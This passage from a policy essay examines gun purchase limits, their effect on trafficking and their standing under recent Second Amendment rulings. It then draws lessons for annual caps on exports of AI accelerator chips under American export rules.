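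There may therefore be no single street price. Cook and Ludwig, in *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market*, argue that well-connected criminals get guns easily while others in the same city find them expensive and hard to get. Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2026), in *Illegal markets*, question whether such a small trade has going prices. Cook and colleagues estimated at most 1,400 gun sales a year in the part of the South Side they studied, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. Paoli and Reuter (2026), in *The policy construction of illegal markets*, find that control rarely reduces the targeted activity much, especially where demand is large. The small size of the gun market is a reason for caution in applying that finding to guns.

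If access to guns depends on connections, a purchase limit should affect some criminals much more than others. A gang member whose cousin has a spare pistol doesn't need a trafficker. Cook and Leitzel point out that someone without such contacts is more likely to depend on an organised seller. The limit affects that seller, who has to find 17 buyers to get round it.

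## Are purchase limits constitutional?

Courts could strike down the remaining limits. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit struck down California's limit of one gun a month, and in November 2026 another federal appeals court ruled that New York City must justify its own limit with historical evidence. Neither ruling depended on whether a limit makes trafficking harder. Since 2022, courts have judged gun laws by the words of the Constitution and the laws of earlier centuries, so proof that a limit works is not enough to uphold it.

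### The test since 2022

The Second Amendment protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms", and the Fourteenth Amendment makes it binding on the states. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down New York's requirement that people show an unusual need for self-defence to get a licence to carry a handgun, and set a test for other gun laws. A judge first asks whether the amendment's text covers what the challenger wants to do. If it does, the Constitution presumptively protects that conduct, and the government must show that its rule fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation.

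In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to compare a modern gun law with older ones by their reasons and by the burdens they placed on gun owners. The government doesn't have to find an identical old law, but a modern law with an acceptable purpose still fails if it restricts people more than the founding generation's laws did.

Before *Bruen*, most federal appeals courts weighed a gun law's benefits against its burdens. Under that test, Virginia could have defended its limit with Weil and Knox's finding that the state's share of guns recovered in the Northeast fell by more than half. Such a study can still help show why a legislature acted, but it can't replace the evidence *Bruen* requires that a law fits the nation's historical tradition of gun regulation.

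### Why the text covers a second gun

The leading decision on purchase limits is the Ninth Circuit's *Nguyen v. Bonta*. The plaintiffs were people who wanted to buy more than one gun a month, three gun-rights organisations, and two gun shops and their owners. They argued that California's one-gun-a-month law was invalid in every application. A trial judge agreed in 2024, and three appeals judges unanimously upheld his decision on 20 June 2025, in an opinion by Judge Danielle Forrest.

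Both sides agreed that the law stopped the plaintiffs from buying more than one gun from a licensed dealer within 30 days. California made two arguments that the Second Amendment did not protect such purchases.

California first argued that the amendment guarantees a right to one gun, and the plaintiffs already had at least one each. Forrest replied that the text protects "Arms", in the plural. She added that the word covers other weapons besides guns, so on California's reading a person would have a right to only one weapon of any kind. The plural alone is weak evidence, because "the people" is plural too, and the sentence would read the same if each person could keep a single gun. Her second point is harder to answer, because if California were right, a state could forbid a man who owned a hunting rifle from ever buying a pistol.

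California also argued that the law only slowed people down, since anyone could own a dozen guns after a year. The state relied on *McRorey v. Garland* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit let federal officials delay a gun sale by up to ten days to finish a background check. Forrest distinguished that case because officials use the ten days to find out whether the buyer may legally have a gun, whereas under California's limit "delay itself is the purpose" and even someone who had passed every check had to wait.

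In the Ninth Circuit, a rule that inconveniences gun buyers raises a constitutional question only if it is a "meaningful constraint" on getting a gun. Forrest explained the phrase with two earlier cases. In one, Alameda County's zoning rules made it almost impossible to open a new gun shop in parts of the county. The court upheld them because the county already had ten gun shops, one of them about 600 feet from the proposed site. In the other, the court upheld a ban on gun sales on state property because customers could buy the same guns down the street. A Californian who had just bought a gun had no such alternative, because no dealer in the state could sell him another for 30 days.

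Forrest also objected to rationing a right by the month. She doubted that anyone would accept a limit of one protest or one worship service a month. She asked what would stop a state from making buyers wait six months or a year instead, and California's lawyer had no answer at the hearing.

### The old laws that California offered

The state then had to show a historical tradition of similar regulation. It first asked the court to compare old and new laws loosely, because the Supreme Court had said in *Bruen* that "unprecedented societal concerns or dramatic technological changes" might call for "a more nuanced approach". California argued that early legislators had no reason to forbid bulk purchases, because craftsmen made guns slowly by hand and nobody could walk into a shop and buy ten.

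This request mattered because, under *Bruen*, the lack of a similar rule at the founding counts against a modern law if the problem it addresses already existed then.

The court refused the request because it found that illegal gun dealing was an old problem. In 1619, Virginia made selling guns to Native Americans a hanging offence, and in the 1670s its legislators complained that colonists were still selling them in great quantities. During the Civil War era, the Du Pont company told its agents not to sell gunpowder to buyers who might smuggle it to the seceding states. California had also undermined its own argument by telling a court in another case that cheap, concealable guns became widely available between 1828 and 1854. Forrest concluded that modern trafficking differed from earlier trafficking only in degree.

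The state's lawyers had collected laws from three centuries, and the court found none of them close enough.

| Earlier laws | Example | Why they did not support the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on selling guns to groups considered dangerous | Colonial bans on sales to Native Americans; Mississippi's 1878 ban on selling deadly weapons to drunk people | They restricted particular groups, while California restricted nearly everyone |
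| Bans on types of weapon | Georgia, 1837; Tennessee, 1838 | People could still buy other pistols |
| Licensing | City ordinances of the late nineteenth century | Qualifying for a licence is a smaller burden than a 30-day ban |
| Taxes | Georgia's 1866 tax on each dog or gun above three on plantations in three counties | They did not limit how many guns a person could acquire |
| Sales registers | Illinois, 1881; District of Columbia, 1892 | They placed no burden on the buyer |
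| Limits on carrying guns in certain places | Virginia colony, seventeenth century | It restricted how many guns a person carried, not how many he bought |

The court considered the last of these the closest match. The Virginia colony forbade people to carry more than one gun and ten charges of powder, but only near a Native American town or more than three miles from an English plantation. The law seems to have lasted only a few years, and the colony had opened the trade by 1676, a century before independence. By the founding, Americans commonly carried several single-shot pistols, and shops often sold them in pairs. Even if the Virginia law had been similar enough, Forrest wrote, a single example would not establish a tradition.

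### What the decision left open

Judge John Owens joined the opinion in full but added a short concurrence. He stressed that the ruling concerned only the one-gun-a-month law and that history might support other ways of restricting bulk and straw purchases, though he did not say which ones.

California did not ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the judgment took effect in August 2025. The state therefore avoided the risk of a Supreme Court ruling that could have ended purchase limits nationwide. It replaced its old limit with the current one of three guns in 30 days.

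The new limit is easier to defend, because few people want a fourth gun within a month, but it could still fail under Forrest's reasoning. She objected to the government controlling how often people may exercise a right, rather than to the specific number of guns, and a cap of three also controls that. California would have to argue that a looser cap is no longer a meaningful constraint, or that it is one of the other methods Owens had in mind. Its case would be weak if a judge required historical evidence, since none of the historical laws in the first case limited how many guns a person could buy.

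The limits in Los Angeles and Inglewood are more vulnerable to challenge. They allow one handgun a month, and federal judges in California must follow *Nguyen*. The cities can point out that their rules don't cover rifles and shotguns, while the law in *Nguyen* covered every firearm. But a Los Angeles resident who wants a second handgun still has to wait as long as that law required.

Virginia could argue that its law, unlike California's, gives ordinary law-abiding buyers a way to buy two pistols in the same month. Forrest rejected the comparison with licensing partly because ordinary Californians had no procedure for getting permission to buy a second gun sooner. Virginians have two, the State Police certificate and the concealed-carry permit. The permit exemption made the law less effective against traffickers, but it may be the state's best defence in court.

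The certificate helps Virginia less than it first appears to, because the police can refuse it if they find the applicant's reason unacceptable. In *Bruen*, the Supreme Court objected to licensing officials judging whether a person's reasons were good enough. A certificate that the police had to issue to anyone who passed the enhanced check would be legally safer. Maryland faces a similar problem because its State Police approve extra purchases only in limited circumstances.

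### The case for the limits

The best argument for a purchase limit rests on the purpose of the right, whose core the Supreme Court has described as the use of arms by law-abiding people to defend their homes. A person who buys a pistol on 1 March can defend his home with it from then on, even if he cannot buy another that month. Forrest's comparison with worship is weakest here, because someone limited to one service a month cannot worship with others on the remaining Sundays, while a gun owner can still use his first gun as he waits for a second.

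A second gun can meet a different need from the first. A woman might reasonably want a small pistol to carry and a shotgun for her house, but California's old rule would have made her wait a month between purchases. A limit on handguns alone would let her buy both on the same day. How much a limit burdens lawful owners therefore depends heavily on which guns it covers.

Supporters also have a respectable argument that limits should pass the first step of the test. In *McRorey*, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that the Second Amendment does not on its face protect a right to "purchase" guns, though it does forbid rules that amount to a ban. On that view, a limit that allows 12 guns a year should survive because it doesn't stop anyone from being armed. A brief by Gun Violence Prevention Groups (2025), filed in a case about Hawaii's gun laws, argued that a rule on acquiring guns does not automatically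 require a full historical review. But the Fifth Circuit has since struck down the bar on handgun sales to out-of-state residents, so it is unlikely to approve every restriction that only delays a purchase.

In their historical argument, the limits' defenders could make more of another seventeenth-century Virginia law. Under it, a colonist found near a Native American town with more arms or ammunition than he needed for himself was guilty of selling arms to Native Americans, even if nobody had seen him trade. The legislators had banned the sales, found the ban hard to enforce, and so treated a surplus of guns as proof of trafficking. A purchase limit depends on the same inference, since few people need ten pistols at once for their own use. Robert Spitzer explains in his 2017 survey of early gun laws, which Forrest cited, that colonial restrictions had limited effect because the trade was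 profitable and hard to monitor. Modern legislators give much the same reason for restricting purchases instead of relying on prosecutions for illegal resale.

This argument shows that early legislators sometimes treated quantity as a sign of trafficking, but it rests on a short-lived rule from one colony that applied on the frontier, not in shops. Relying on laws that singled out Native Americans is also uncomfortable. The Ninth Circuit was willing to consider such laws as evidence of how people understood the right, but Justice Clarence Thomas has called them "cautionary tales".

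A judge could uphold a purchase limit by defining the historical tradition broadly, as keeping guns from dangerous people by indirect means. A judge who looked for an early law restricting how many guns ordinary people could buy would strike the limit down, as the Ninth Circuit did. *Rahimi* leaves some room for the broader approach, but it requires courts to compare the burdens of modern and historical laws. That favours the narrower approach, because a purchase limit restricts nearly everyone in order to stop a few.

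### New York City and New Jersey

New York City's limit of one handgun every 90 days has reached the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, in two cases. In *Knight v. City of New York*, decided on 13 January 2026, the court ruled that a would-be gun dealer had no standing to challenge the limit because he had not shown that it harmed him personally, so it did not consider whether the limit was constitutional. The court let him continue a separate challenge to the city's rule that dealers must have business premises there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Would-Be Gun Dealer Revives Challenge to New York License Rules* (2026).

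City residents brought the other case, *Mills v. New York City*, so standing was less of an obstacle. Bloomberg Law's *Challenge to NYC’s Gun Laws Reaches Circuit* (2025) reported that they challenged the 90-day rule, licensing fees of more than $300 and a cap of two handguns on a carry licence. They also challenged a rule against carrying more than one handgun at a time. Judge John Koeltl dismissed the whole complaint in September 2024, according to the court order in Justia's *Mills et al v. New York City, New York* (2024).

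The appeals judges seemed to doubt the lower court's ruling when they heard the case on 18 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Second Circuit Questions Rejection of NYC Handgun Challenge* (2025) reported that Judge Michael Park summarised the lower court's reasoning as "you can defend yourself with one gun" and said he did not see how that followed from *Bruen*. That reasoning is close to the best argument for purchase limits, so his reaction was a bad sign for the city.

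A year later, the panel revived most of the case. Charles quotes its finding that the 90-day rules "seek in every case to delay licensed individuals' acquisition of handguns". That finding was enough for the challenge to pass the first step, so the city must now show the trial court that the rules fit the historical tradition. The panel did not strike down any of the rules, and the claim about fees remains dismissed. The police had already repealed the two-handgun cap in August 2024.

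New York City says its 90-day rule deters straw purchases. The trial judge doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, so the city can cite the same historical laws that California did and hope for a different result. But its task is harder than California's. The wait is three times as long, and it applies to people who have already passed the city's licensing checks, so the city can't easily present the delay as a way to find out whether a buyer is dangerous. It has to argue that a person it has licensed may still be buying for someone else.

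In *Struck v. Davenport*, the challengers to New Jersey's one-handgun-a-month law asked for a ruling without a trial in September 2026 (Knighton, 2026, *FPC Asks for Summary Judgement*). They and the state were still arguing the case in late November (Edwards, 2026, *New Jersey Can't Turn a Constitutional Right Into a Monthly Quota*).

New Jersey is in the Third Circuit, so neither the California decision nor the New York one binds the judge. The state can argue that its limit covers only handguns and that buyers can still get a rifle or shotgun in the meantime. But it faces the same problem as New York City, because a buyer with two valid permits has passed a background check for each handgun and must still wait 30 days to use the second. The losing side will probably appeal. If the Third Circuit upheld the limit, its disagreement with the Ninth Circuit would make the Supreme Court more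 likely to take the issue.

### Hawaii's permits

The Ninth Circuit has been more receptive to procedural rules. On 22 September 2026, it upheld two of Hawaii's gun laws in *Yukutake v. Lopez*. The 11-judge panel split six to five, according to *New: 9th Circuit Upholds Hawaii Handgun Permit Deadline* (Clark, 2026).

One of the Hawaii laws gives a person 30 days to buy a handgun after getting a permit. The state originally allowed only ten days, and lengthened the period after the plaintiffs sued. The other law requires owners of certain newly acquired guns to take them to a police station for inspection within five days, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Yukutake v. Lopez* (2025), an earlier ruling in the case that the court has since vacated.

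The majority relied on a footnote in *Bruen* where the Supreme Court said its decision did not cast doubt on the "shall-issue" licensing laws of 43 states. These laws require officials to give a carry licence to anyone who meets set conditions. The Ninth Circuit applied the same presumption of constitutionality to permits for buying a gun. Challengers can overcome it by showing that a state has abused its system, for example with very long waits or exorbitant fees. The court found that Hawaii's rules imposed only "modest, procedural burdens", according to Maui Now's *Ninth Circuit upholds Hawaiʻi firearm licensing requirements* (2026).

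In dissent, Judge Ryan Nelson argued that the footnote only illustrated how to apply the test and did not exempt licensing laws from it. *You Had Me at Mahalo* (Turley, 2026), a law professor's criticism of the ruling, adds that the footnote concerned licences to carry guns, not to buy them, and that states could use the decision to keep adding obstacles. The objection about carrying has some force, but a background check serves the same purpose before a purchase as before a carry licence, so it would be odd to allow it only for the licence.

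The ruling helps defend the permits that support some purchase limits. New Jersey can cite it, though not as binding authority, to defend requiring a separate permit for each handgun. The ruling offers much less support for the 30-day limit itself. Hawaii sets a deadline for using a permit, but a resident who wants three handguns can apply for three permits, whereas a purchase limit makes a qualified buyer wait between purchases no matter how many forms he completes. *Nguyen* similarly described licensing as a lesser burden than a 30-day ban.

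States could therefore try to turn their limits into licensing rules. A legislature might let anyone buy one handgun a month after an ordinary background check, and require a further permit to buy two or more. To benefit from *Yukutake*, the law would have to set objective conditions for the permit and require officials to decide promptly. Collectors would have to complete some extra paperwork. A straw purchaser with a clean record could also get the permit, but he would have to tell the police in advance that he planned to buy more than one handgun.

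### The Supreme Court

A one-vote majority is a weak basis for new laws, particularly since the Supreme Court could review the Hawaii ruling. Idaho and other states had already argued, in a brief published by the South Carolina Attorney General, that the Ninth Circuit's "meaningful constraint" test has no basis in the Second Amendment's text. If the Supreme Court agreed, governments would need historical support for many more rules on buying guns. That would make little difference to one-gun-a-month laws, which the Ninth Circuit already considers a meaningful constraint, but it would endanger the permit systems that states might use instead.

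Earlier in 2026, the Supreme Court struck down Hawaii's rule that people with carry permits needed the owner's permission to bring a gun onto private property open to the public (*Wolford v. Lopez*). The Daily Signal's *SCOTUS Shoots Down Requiring Permission to Carry Handgun in Public Accommodations* quotes the majority's objection that the rule severely restricted people who had already met the state's "rigorous requirements" for a permit. Opponents of the purchase limits in New York City and New Jersey can make the same argument about buyers who hold a licence or permit and still have to wait.

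The Supreme Court's pending case on rifle bans concerns which guns people may own, not how quickly they may buy them, so it is unlikely to settle whether purchase limits are valid. But if the justices held that the Second Amendment does not protect certain semiautomatic rifles, states could limit purchases of those rifles without having to show historical support. That would help Maryland, which counts "assault weapons" towards its limit, but it would not help states defend limits on ordinary handguns.

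The justices could also explain when a modern problem justifies a looser comparison with old laws. States may defend rifle bans by pointing to changes in technology, as California did with the mass production of guns. If the justices accepted that reasoning, New York City and New Jersey would have a better chance of defending their purchase limits as a response to bulk buying. If the justices instead required a close match, the limits would probably be struck down, because no one has yet identified an early American law that capped gun purchases.

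### Why reports are safer than limits

Multiple-sale reporting avoids most of these difficulties because the buyer leaves the shop with both guns the same day. The reporting rule is therefore hard to describe as a constraint on acquiring them, and a challenge to it may fail at the first step.

If a judge did ask for historical support for a reporting rule, the government would have much better evidence than California had for its purchase limit. In 1881 Illinois required dealers to keep a register of every sale of a pistol or other concealable weapon. In 1892 Congress made dealers in the District of Columbia record each buyer's name and address. California cited both laws in *Nguyen* without success, because the Ninth Circuit held that making dealers register and track sales does not burden the purchaser. That holding would help a government defend a reporting rule.

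The match isn't perfect. Those laws date from about a century after the Second Amendment, and the Supreme Court has not settled how much weight such late evidence deserves. A dealer also reveals less about his customers by keeping a register in his shop than by sending their names to ATF. The objection that the government is building a list of gun owners is mainly about privacy, and the gun industry's lawsuits over the rifle reports relied on limits Congress had placed on ATF, not on the Second Amendment. The Fifth Circuit has yet to decide how the amendment applies to federal record-keeping rules.

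Opponents of purchase limits sometimes argue that sales records make the limits unnecessary. A commentary on the California case, the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit shoots down California's gun limit law*, argues that the state already registers every sale, so a trafficker who bought three guns in June to sell to criminals in July would be "amazingly foolish". Many traffickers have taken such risks, including the Alabama man who kept buying from the same shop. Registering his purchases would have made him easier to catch, but it would not have stopped the sales. A lawyer who relies on sales records to oppose a limit will also find it awkward to challenge the record-keeping later.

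## What do these laws imply for caps on buying AI chips?

Experience with these gun laws is useful to anyone designing a cap on AI chips, mostly as a warning about proxy buyers and missing records. But an annual cap on purchases suits chips badly. One handgun is dangerous by itself, whereas training a leading AI model takes many thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips (such as data-centre GPUs) that train and run these models. The danger therefore depends on how many accelerators a buyer can use together, not on how many they bought this year. The United States wrote an annual cap into its export rules in January 2025 but never enforced it.

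### Why some people want to limit chips

Governments can control chips more easily than the software that runs on them, because chips have to be shipped. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, made the main official statement of this argument in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau pointed out that a thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can copy them and send them anywhere at once.

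Leading developers had increased the computing power used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and they planned far larger chip clusters by 2030. The bureau reasoned that a country or company without a large cluster could not train the most advanced models. It worried that such models would help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance.

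Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) had argued more broadly, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that chips are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms, and that only a few companies can make the best ones. One of their suggestions was an international register of AI chips.

### An allowance of 1,700 chips a year

The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies based in 18 friendly places, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally have bought the chips without a licence after certifying how they would use them. Sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo would still have faced a presumption of refusal.

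For companies everywhere else, the bureau created the Low Processing Performance exception for small purchases. It let each company receive up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" per calendar year without a licence. This measure combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on, so a faster chip uses more of the allowance.

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. That is 15,800 units each, about the rating of an Nvidia H100, a chip that was widely used for training. At that rating, the yearly allowance of 26.9 million units covers about 1,700 H100s. The bureau said this was well below the number needed to train the most advanced models.

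A company that wanted more could apply for a licence, much as a Virginian can apply to the State Police for a certificate to buy several handguns. The bureau would normally have approved applications until the country reached its own limit, and refused them after that. Data-centre operators could also seek approval as "validated end users", which would have allowed them far more chips in return for security measures and regular reports.

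| Buyer | Limit in the Diffusion Rule | Approximate H100s | What the limit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company using the low-volume exception | 26.9 million units per calendar year | 1,700 | Chips received that year |
| One country, through ordinary licences | 790 million units for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Chips installed |
| One country that had given security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion units for 2025 to 2027 | 100,000 | Chips installed |
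| One approved national data-centre company, in each country | 633 million units in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Chips installed |

Only the exception for small buyers resembles a purchase limit. The other three limits applied to the chips in place at any given time, and a chip stopped counting once it broke down or its owner resold it.

### Who would have counted the chips

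The bureau's way of counting avoided some weaknesses of the gun laws. The allowance covered shipments from all sellers combined, so a company couldn't get a fresh 1,700 chips from each supplier. It also belonged to the ultimate parent company, so ten subsidiaries of one group shared a single allowance. Otherwise a group could have got more chips by registering new companies, a problem that doesn't arise when the buyers are individual people, as with pistols. The exception covered only direct exports to the chips' owner, not sales through distributors.

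Much of the count depended on the buyer's honesty, which was its weak point. Before shipping, a seller had to get a signed statement that the buyer had not used up its allowance, then send the bureau a copy within 30 days of the shipment. The prescribed wording described the chips in general terms but did not require a quantity. Buyers also had to tell the bureau when they reached the limit. A dishonest buyer could have signed the same statement for three suppliers, and none of them would have known about the others' sales. Virginia's system is stricter, because the State Police check a buyer's recent purchases before the dealer hands over the gun.

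Sellers did have to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3.2 million units or more, or about 200 H100s. This worked like a multiple-sale report, except that the notice came before delivery. A buyer could have evaded it in a similar way, by splitting a full year's allowance into nine shipments, each just too small to require notice.

The Diffusion Rule's allowance had another loophole because it restarted every 1 January. A company could have received 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. Virginia's limit instead runs for 30 days from each purchase.

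The small-buyer exception could also have undermined the limits on countries. The bureau planned to measure how much of its 790 million units a country had used by adding up licensed chips, so purchases that needed no licence would apparently not have counted. Thirty unrelated companies, each using its full allowance for one year, could have imported more computing power than the country's licensed allocation for all three years.

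### From the Diffusion Rule to the rules of late 2026

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told his enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The industry and several allied governments had protested against the rule. The bureau did not formally repeal it until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". There is therefore no study like Weil and Knox's for chips, and nobody knows how smugglers would have responded to the cap.

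Current American controls on AI chips depend on what the chip can do, where it is going, who owns the buyer and who will use it. No American rule now in force seems to limit how many chips each buyer can purchase in a year.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule that moved applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau to case-by-case review, provided that each chip had a performance rating below 21,000 units and met a limit on memory speed. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, which is below the performance limit.

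In May, the bureau confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the rule. If there was, Chinese companies may have been able to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence for about 18 months.

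The November rule restricts chip sales by destination and use. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks smugglers are unusually likely to divert them. American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that rents out "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

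Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold for rented computing at 12 million units, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as a linked network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among linked buildings. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

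### How many buyers would it take to assemble 100,000 chips?

Under the Diffusion Rule's annual cap, a buyer who wanted 100,000 H100s would have needed 59 years' worth of allowances. To get them in a single year, a smuggler would have needed 59 companies that appeared to be unrelated. By the same arithmetic, a gun trafficker needs 17 buyers to get 200 handguns a year if each buyer is limited to one handgun a month.

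| Calendar years of buying | Companies needed for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 |

Because the allowance restarted in January, 30 companies could have finished the job within weeks by buying on both sides of the New Year.

Fifty-nine companies are harder to manage than 17 friends and relatives. Assuming an H100 costs $30,000, each company would have to explain how it could afford a $51 million order and where it would put the chips. If each also had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading investigators to the organiser, he would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught. But front companies set up by the same people with the same lawyers and bankers are not independent. His risk could therefore be much lower, or one discovery could expose all the companies.

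The cap would hardly have raised a smuggler's cost per chip. If he spent $1 million to set up each company, spreading that over one year's allowance would add about $590, or 2 per cent, to the price of a chip. A purchase limit can make a small gun deal unprofitable, but it would have almost no such effect on goods this expensive, so a cap on chips would have to work by exposing false buyers. This is an inference from the gun record and assumed prices, not a finding about chip smugglers.

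### Chip smugglers and straw purchasers

Smugglers have already used intermediaries to get around the existing controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Estimates of smuggling are uncertain, but even a tenth of that number would be 45,000 chips.

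Some cases closely resemble straw purchases. The Justice Department has described American chips that went to one company and then on to China, according to a Chinese-language article by Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news outlet, which drew partly on NBC's reporting. The article also reports that in March 2026 the department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China. These allegations are unproven. If the servers cost $40,000 per accelerator, also an assumed price, the total would be around 62,500 accelerators, or 37 years of one company's allowance under the Diffusion Rule.

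The size of this case shows one way a cap could help. A gun trafficker who needs only a few pistols can wait out most purchase limits, but smugglers supplying a large training cluster need too many chips to do the same. A limit of 1,700 a year would force them to split a very large order among dozens of buyers and give officials a reason to ask about any company that wanted more.

The bureau gave reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries as one reason for the Diffusion Rule. A straw purchaser lies about who the gun is for, but a subsidiary may buy openly in its own name and rely on a gap in the law, much like a Virginian who can buy as many handguns as he likes once he has a concealed-carry permit. Officials can deal with the subsidiary by looking up who owns it, but they can't catch a hired intermediary that way, because he may have no visible connection to the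 final user.

### Bulk orders and strict borders

The bureau's rules do not mention guns, so any lesson from gun laws for chip caps is an inference. Bulk buying is a useful warning sign in both markets, but it is a weaker one for chips because a data-centre company may have an excellent reason to buy 10,000 identical accelerators, while few people have a good reason to buy ten identical pistols in an afternoon. Officials would do better to compare the order with the buyer's other circumstances. As with multiple-sale reports, the size of a purchase is much more informative alongside a second piece of evidence. For example, a two-month-old trading firm with a rented office and no large electricity supply should not need 1,700 H100s.

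Chips, like guns, also move from places with lax rules to places with strict ones. The five countries in the November rule play much the same part as the source states along Interstate 95. Gun traffickers may have turned to other southern states after Virginia adopted its limit, and chip smugglers could likewise move from Malaysia to a country not on the list. The bureau seems to expect this, since the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and governments that tolerate evasion could face trade restrictions and other penalties under the rule.

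The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement would have left smugglers fewer places to move to. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that only a global requirement could deal with all the risks of diversion. The case for a national purchase limit on guns rests on the same reasoning. But a worldwide rule burdens many more honest buyers, and their governments complained about the Diffusion Rule.

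Smuggled chips would be harder to trace than guns, because China's authorities, unlike New York's police, have no reason to seize them and send the serial numbers to Washington. Anyone evaluating a cap on chips would therefore have even worse data than researchers have on guns.

### How accelerators differ from guns

Several differences make chips easier to control than handguns. A few companies design and make almost all of the best accelerators, so a government can count them near the start of the supply chain instead of relying on thousands of shops. Sastry and colleagues made this argument about chips without reference to guns. A large cluster is also harder to hide than a handgun because it needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Strangers don't resell large clusters to each other at flea markets, as they do handguns, though individual chips do get resold.

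AI chip buyers are usually companies, so investigators can check their accounts, owners and bank loans. But companies can hide their owners, and someone who loses one front company can register another. The Diffusion Rule sensibly addressed this by counting purchases by parent company, but that could work only if the seller or the Bureau of Industry and Security could identify the parent.

No constitutional amendment protects the right to buy AI chips, so a government defending a cap would not have to find an eighteenth-century precedent. Chip companies could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers, as gun dealers unsuccessfully argued when they challenged rifle sale reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for its chip rules. That law covers exports, so a cap on what an American company could buy for use at home would probably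 need new legislation.

Rented computing weakens a purchase limit more than any other difference between AI chips and guns. A shooter needs to have the gun with him, but an AI developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia without owning or handling them. A cap on purchases would count those chips against the data centre's owner and miss the developer. The bureau gave this as its reason for the November rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule aims to bring the controls on remote use closer to those on physical shipments.

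That rule is based on how much computing customers use, not on how many chips anyone buys. It also covers a change of use after the original sale, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs permission before it rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers. Gun laws have no real counterpart, because people can't rent remote use of a gun. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, so officials have to work out whether a customer is really running one, which they can't tell by counting chips.

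### Limits on stock and limits on rate

A purchase limit makes more sense if each extra item adds roughly the same amount of harm. If a limit keeps 100 guns from criminals and nobody replaces them, it has done some good, even if thousands of other guns get through. With AI training, the danger doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips. A developer with a tenth of the chips needed for a leading model may get nothing beyond what existing models can already do until it has enough to train something new.

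A government that wants to keep a developer below such a threshold has to limit the total number of chips the developer can use. With an annual cap of *C* chips and a starting stock of *S*, a developer can hold *S* + *C* × *T* chips after *T* years. The annual cap doesn't limit *S*, and it lets the total grow every year. A limit on stock applies to the total, regardless of when the developer bought the chips.

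The Diffusion Rule followed this logic for large users. Its country and data-centre limits applied to what the bureau called "cumulative installed base", and it set the data-centre limits about a year behind the clusters that the leading models would need. The bureau used an annual rate only for buyers it thought too small to matter, though it did not argue in general for limiting total stock rather than the rate of purchase.

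A reasonable counterargument is that handguns can last for generations, while accelerators wear out or become too slow to justify the electricity they use. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a company limited to buying 1,700 a year can never have more than about 8,500 working at once. An annual cap therefore also loosely limits how many working chips a company can have. One company would not reach 100,000 even after 59 years, although twelve companies could by pooling their chips.

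A limit on stock is also harder to enforce than a limit on purchases. An official can check a purchase when it happens, but to work out a company's stock, he has to know what it bought before the rule began, what it has sold and what has broken. The Diffusion Rule's country limits did not count chips exported before 2025. The official also has to decide when chips in different buildings count as one cluster. The November rule includes a test for linked data centres that is meant to settle this.

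Smaller clusters can make up some of the difference by running longer. A training run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take 8,500 chips about three years, if the work divides perfectly. Most developers would not wait that long for a model that rivals could overtake in the meantime. A limit on the total computing used in each training run would cover these longer runs too, but inspectors would have to see how the owner was using the chips.

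*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. It would have governments both monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and cap the computing used in a training run. The monitoring threshold is about a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance, so it would catch far more evasion but also bring many universities and small companies under inspection.

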